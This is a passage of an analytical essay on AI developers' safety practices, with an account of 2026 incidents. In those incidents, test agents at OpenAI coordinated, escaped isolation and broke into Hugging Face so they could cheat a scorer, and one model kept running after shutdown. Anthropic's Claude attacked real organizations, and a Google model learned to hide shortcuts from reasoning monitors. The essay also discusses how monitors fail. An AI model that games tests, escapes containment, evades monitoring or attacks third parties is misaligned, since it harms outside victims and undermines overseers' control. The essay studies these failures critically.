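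Appointing an internal critic may achieve little by itself. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a designated devil's advocate had limited effect because the dissent was not sincere or the rest of the group saw it as a formality. They argue that a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and real influence over the outcome.

Their more promising example comes from the engineers who keep large online services running. Management agrees in advance to an "error budget", a limit on how unreliable a service may become, and to delay new features if the service exceeds it. Leaders can usually still override the limit, but the process is designed to subject them to scrutiny when they do, including a written review. An AI developer could treat its safety thresholds the same way. This would be harder, though, because outages are frequent enough to count and directly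 cost the company money, whereas a developer may get no such feedback before a catastrophe.

Lawmakers have done more about incidents. Under the EU code, a company has 2 days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must also analyze the root cause and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines help regulators more than staff in the first hour of an emergency, who still need a rehearsed plan.

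Employees also have more ways to report concerns. SB 53 extends protections for whistleblowers, and the AI Office has opened a reporting tool for them. But in its 2026 index, the institute faults Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement like the one that silenced the risk officer in the 2023 story.

### Secrecy and safe design

Some research findings could help people build dangerous systems, and so could published weights. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest that an internal board review research before publication. They also want developers to keep the weights of their most powerful models private and offer controlled access instead. The EU code mentions withholding weights at first as one possible safeguard, but a company may publish them if it judges the risk acceptable. The code does not require a review board for research papers.

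Information security has made more progress on paper. The paper's goal is to stop criminals, rivals and governments from stealing weights, and it warns that developers may eventually need to match the best government agencies. The EU code specifies many of the measures:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model;
- encryption of weights in storage and transit;
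- background checks on people who could get access to them;
- isolated computing environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out;
- frequent attempts by red teams to break in.

Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. However, the code's minimum standard is lower than the one intended in the paper. It requires protection against insiders and against a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. A company must plan for a stronger attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, only if it expects one. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how well any developer meets the standard, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting weights.

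The paper's design advice consists of five principles from safety engineering. Defense in depth means layering several safeguards. Redundancy means that the failure of one safety component cannot by itself cause a catastrophe. Loose coupling keeps a fault in one part from spreading, which addresses Perrow's concern. Separation of duties prevents any one person or system from controlling everything. Fail-safe design makes a system fail in the least harmful way, for instance by cutting off a model's access to outside tools when its monitoring stops working.

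The EU code applies some of these ideas in particular places. It limits how many people can access the weights directly, and its preferred management structure separates risk monitoring from product development. It does not make the five principles general requirements.

### The Swiss cheese model and its limits

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate defense in depth with the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm occurs only when the holes in every slice line up. Their safeguards include red teaming, information security, transparency, safety culture and detection of anomalous behavior.

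If three layered safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures, independently of one another, only 0.1% of failures get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event or condition that defeats all the layers at once, about 5.1% get through (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001).

| Invented assumptions | Failures that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
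| The same, with a 5% chance of common-cause failure | 5.1% |
| Four such layers, with a 5% chance of common-cause failure | 5.0% |
| Three such layers, with a 2.5% chance of common-cause failure | 2.6% |
| Three independent layers, each missing 30% | 2.7% |

If a single cause can defeat every layer of protection, adding a fourth layer barely reduces the danger, while halving the chance of that cause nearly halves it. A rushed launch at an AI developer could shorten testing, weaken monitoring and postpone security work all at once. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them could fool both the internal evaluators and the outside red team.

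Kroll and colleagues object to the Swiss cheese model itself. They describe it as an older idea that assumes failures are random, whereas in real organizations the holes have causes, such as incentives and haste, and tend to open together. They also argue that safety belongs to the whole system of people, machines and institutions, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. On this view, adding safeguards to an AI model may leave the real hazard in place, and it would be better to design the hazard out.

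Safety culture is a particular problem for the picture of safeguards as layers. Kroll and colleagues repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. A company can write a policy inviting staff to object, but whether an objection stops a launch depends on who holds power and whether the company decided beforehand to accept the loss.

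The 2023 paper contains a partial reply, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not think technical filters are enough. They call for layers of defense with different strengths and weaknesses, so that a common cause is less likely to defeat them all. They also say that a strong safety culture requires members to internalize safe practices and not just follow rules, and one of their diagrams places developers within a wider social and technical system.

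But counting culture as one more slice understates its importance. A poor culture can weaken every other safeguard and make a common-cause failure more likely. In the last row of the table, more careless work at each layer raises the share of missed failures from 0.1% to 2.7%. The Swiss cheese model is still a good argument against relying on a single safeguard, but it is a poor way to estimate how safe a developer is.

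Besides disagreeing with the diagram, Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of existential risk from AI, especially for hypothetical future inventions, because they think it draws attention away from how harm arises in actual systems. Their organizational advice does not depend on that judgment, since a developer that fears human extinction has at least as much reason to protect dissent and investigate near misses as one concerned with faulty medical software.

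### Safety research and safetywashing

The last suggestion is that at least 30% of a developer's research scientists should work on safety, so that knowledge of how to control models keeps up with their abilities. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate of fifty papers on general AI capabilities for every one on safety. Neither the EU code nor the main duties in SB 53 set a quota for safety researchers, though the code requires staff, money and computing power "appropriate" to the risks. None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index measures the share of researchers who work on safety.

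A quota would also be easy to game, because a company could relabel ordinary product research. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want developers to measure whether a technique improves safety relative to general capability. A model that gives more truthful answers only because it knows more may be more reliable, but it could also be more useful to an attacker. A better method of detecting hidden misbehavior can reduce risk without making the model better at writing code. Without that comparison, outsiders cannot easily tell safety progress from safetywashing. Safetywashing can also mean advertising a commitment to safety while assigning very few researchers to it.

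In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that most organizations relied on gut feeling and appeals to authority to judge whether a technique reduced risk. A more measurable approach would be to give many models the same capability tests and the same safety test, then calculate how closely the two rankings match. A correlation near 1 would mean that more capable models almost always score higher on the safety test, so a developer could improve its safety score just by building a more capable model.

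The method can expose a misleading measure of progress without showing which measures are good. A benchmark could be uncorrelated with capability because it measures something trivial. A highly correlated benchmark may still measure something that matters. For example, a medical model that makes fewer errors is safer for patients even if the improvement came from general ability. The result would also apply only to the models tested, and newer ones might behave differently.

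Safetywashing remains a concern. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index said companies promoted their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. The index uses several safety benchmarks, including some from the Center for AI Safety, and its reviewers cautioned that passing them showed little more than "basic functionality".

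## Accidents and missed warnings at AI developers since 2023

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident left a better record of how a developer's staff react when something goes wrong than published policies and test scores, which reveal little about those reactions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

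OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models on isolated machines and left off the safeguards used in its products, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. Many copies ran at once as agents that could take actions on a computer, and OpenAI intended each copy to work alone. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

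According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs of the incident appeared weeks earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking for it in a shared internal service. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

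A security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. Staff investigated on July 5 and found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service. They rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on July 7.

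The models got past their isolation again the next day. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as OpenAI reported in a longer technical account.

When Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. On July 19, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI staff to the agents, which by then had also broken into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The next day, staff found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model and related models by July 23, but on July 29 staff found one more version still running.

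More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the breach, which gave people time to step in, so this was not a tightly coupled system in Perrow's sense. One team knew about the message board in May and the on-call staff knew in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. They therefore treated the outage as a set of holes to patch, when it was also a sign that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue. In its blog post of August 26, the company wrote that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical account published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have".

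### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

That estimate makes the old arrangements look slightly better than they were, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. An alert also achieves nothing if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did on June 27. The agents also reached stored credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. This could have led to a common-cause failure, in which one intrusion defeated both a barrier and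 the monitoring meant to detect that the barrier had failed.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the break-in. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

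The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened before the Challenger launch. But OpenAI's published plan does not specify who will have the authority to refuse a restart, and restarting too soon was the last mistake before the breach.

### How far the models were to blame

Hendrycks and colleagues would classify much of the agents' behavior under rogue AIs. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some went ahead after writing in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

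The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes findings from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. They had quickly worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but judged that the automated scorer might detect this. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could avoid detection. This was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past.

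OpenAI had encouraged this behavior without realizing it. In one training task, an agent broke into the place where the answer was stored, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. The company's later review found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The tests also encouraged the behavior, since their 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

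OpenAI called the incident "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. Critics think this treats the problem as too ordinary, as though better security and a list of corrected behaviors would solve it. They add that the combination may not stay rare. Developers train models to persist because persistence is useful, and OpenAI concedes that it is hard to ensure every training task can be solved as intended. If a developer blocks each cheat as it appears, the model may keep looking for new ones and learn to hide them. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubted that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents. OpenAI partly accepts this, calling the break-in a "warning shot" and saying it is working on general methods as well as specific fixes.

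The critics are probably right that such behavior will recur, which makes the organizational failure more serious. If a developer must expect some of its models to misbehave, its safety depends on stopping them at the first sign. If OpenAI's staff had halted the tests in June and found out what the message board meant, the July attack on another company would probably not have happened, although OpenAI would still have had a model that was inclined to cheat.

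Almost everything outsiders know about those decisions comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the METR and Redwood inquiry, for which the three spent six days at the company. OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, a period after the on-call staff had let the June run continue. The Challenger commission, by contrast, could trace memos back nine years. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

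### Mistakes at Anthropic and Google

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests involving Irregular, an outside firm. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. TechSpot attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one case, Claude attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's.

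At first, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It revised that view in an alignment assessment on September 9, concluding that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the target was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended.

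The first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, so the outside review was useful before it began. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks and broad access to staff and records, a much better basis for judging the organization than OpenAI's six days.

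Google's mistake was closer to the sign error at OpenAI in 2019. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop might have looked like success, but the model had learned not to mention some of its shortcuts. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

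Both cases cast doubt on monitoring models' reasoning, the safeguard that OpenAI has just extended. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat the target as simulated. In Google's case, a small training error made the reasoning less informative. Developers that rely on reading their models' reasoning therefore also have to avoid damaging it through their own mistakes.

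### The testimony of former employees

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members to other groups. In October 2024, it disbanded another team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for more powerful AI.

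Miles Brundage, who had led that advisory team, left at the same time. The following March, he criticized a company post about the cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Shortly after Leike left, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision, and the company released former employees from the agreements. The 2023 paper's fictional risk officer had signed a similar agreement. OpenAI's agreements covered ordinary staff and came to light partly because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, refused to sign. Because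 of these agreements, the silence of former employees before May 2024 does not show that they were satisfied.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, he argued that the company moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. He wrote that OpenAI's approach of finding problems after release and then improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He also said that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wants developers to plan releases slowly and with "layers of redundancy", as Chen reported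 in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That is compatible with Robinson's complaint, because a company's safeguards can improve steadily and still fall behind its models' capabilities. His argument also exposes a weakness in staged release, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, because learning from early failures works only while those failures stay small.

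Leike, Brundage and Robinson all worked on safety or policy at OpenAI, and over more than two years they made similar complaints about its priorities. People who resign in protest are not typical of a company's staff, and those who stay may have good reasons to be more confident. The complaints still make haste a plausible explanation for decisions that OpenAI has not explained, though they don't show that haste caused the Hugging Face break-in.

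OpenAI's recent conduct is evidence against the harshest reading of this testimony. After the break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

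The shelved release is better evidence of caution than the pause. OpenAI stopped training only after its models had harmed another company, and by late August it also faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, before the public had used the model. Bad test results can therefore stop a launch at OpenAI, at least in the months after an embarrassing accident. Outsiders cannot tell whether such results would have stopped one a year earlier.

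### Drift or learning

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms by which organizations drift toward failure, which can help interpret this mixed record. The first two, production pressure and false assurance from past success, were both at work before the Challenger launch. The third is structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of work keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even when no one hides anything. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight as regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee. For example, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

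Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in when discussing false assurance, but it fits structural secrecy better, because staff saw the warnings and the leaders in charge did not learn what they meant. The evidence for production pressure comes mainly from former employees. Oversight of AI developers barely existed to begin with, so it has had little chance to erode.

They admit that they cannot prove their case. A drift toward disaster can be fully documented only after the disaster, and resignations and revised safety policies would also be expected at organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They add that people in AI safety are far more aware of these dangers than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough.

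One proposed test is to collect every published version of the developers' safety policies and record whether each change made the rules stricter or looser. Researchers would then compare the dates of these changes with the dates of safety incidents and competitors' moves. If developers are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and tend to strengthen or clarify the limits. If they are drifting, the rules should loosen after competitors' moves, and clauses that let a company respond to its rivals should become entrenched.

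Nobody has yet done the full comparison, and the available examples are mixed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule followed a safety incident, which suggests learning. Several developers have weakened their pledges to pause or tied them to competitors' behavior, which looks more like drift. The dates will often be hard to interpret, because a major developer rarely goes long without either a safety finding or a rival's launch. The test also covers only what companies write down, and OpenAI already had an incident-response process when its on-call staff let the June run continue.
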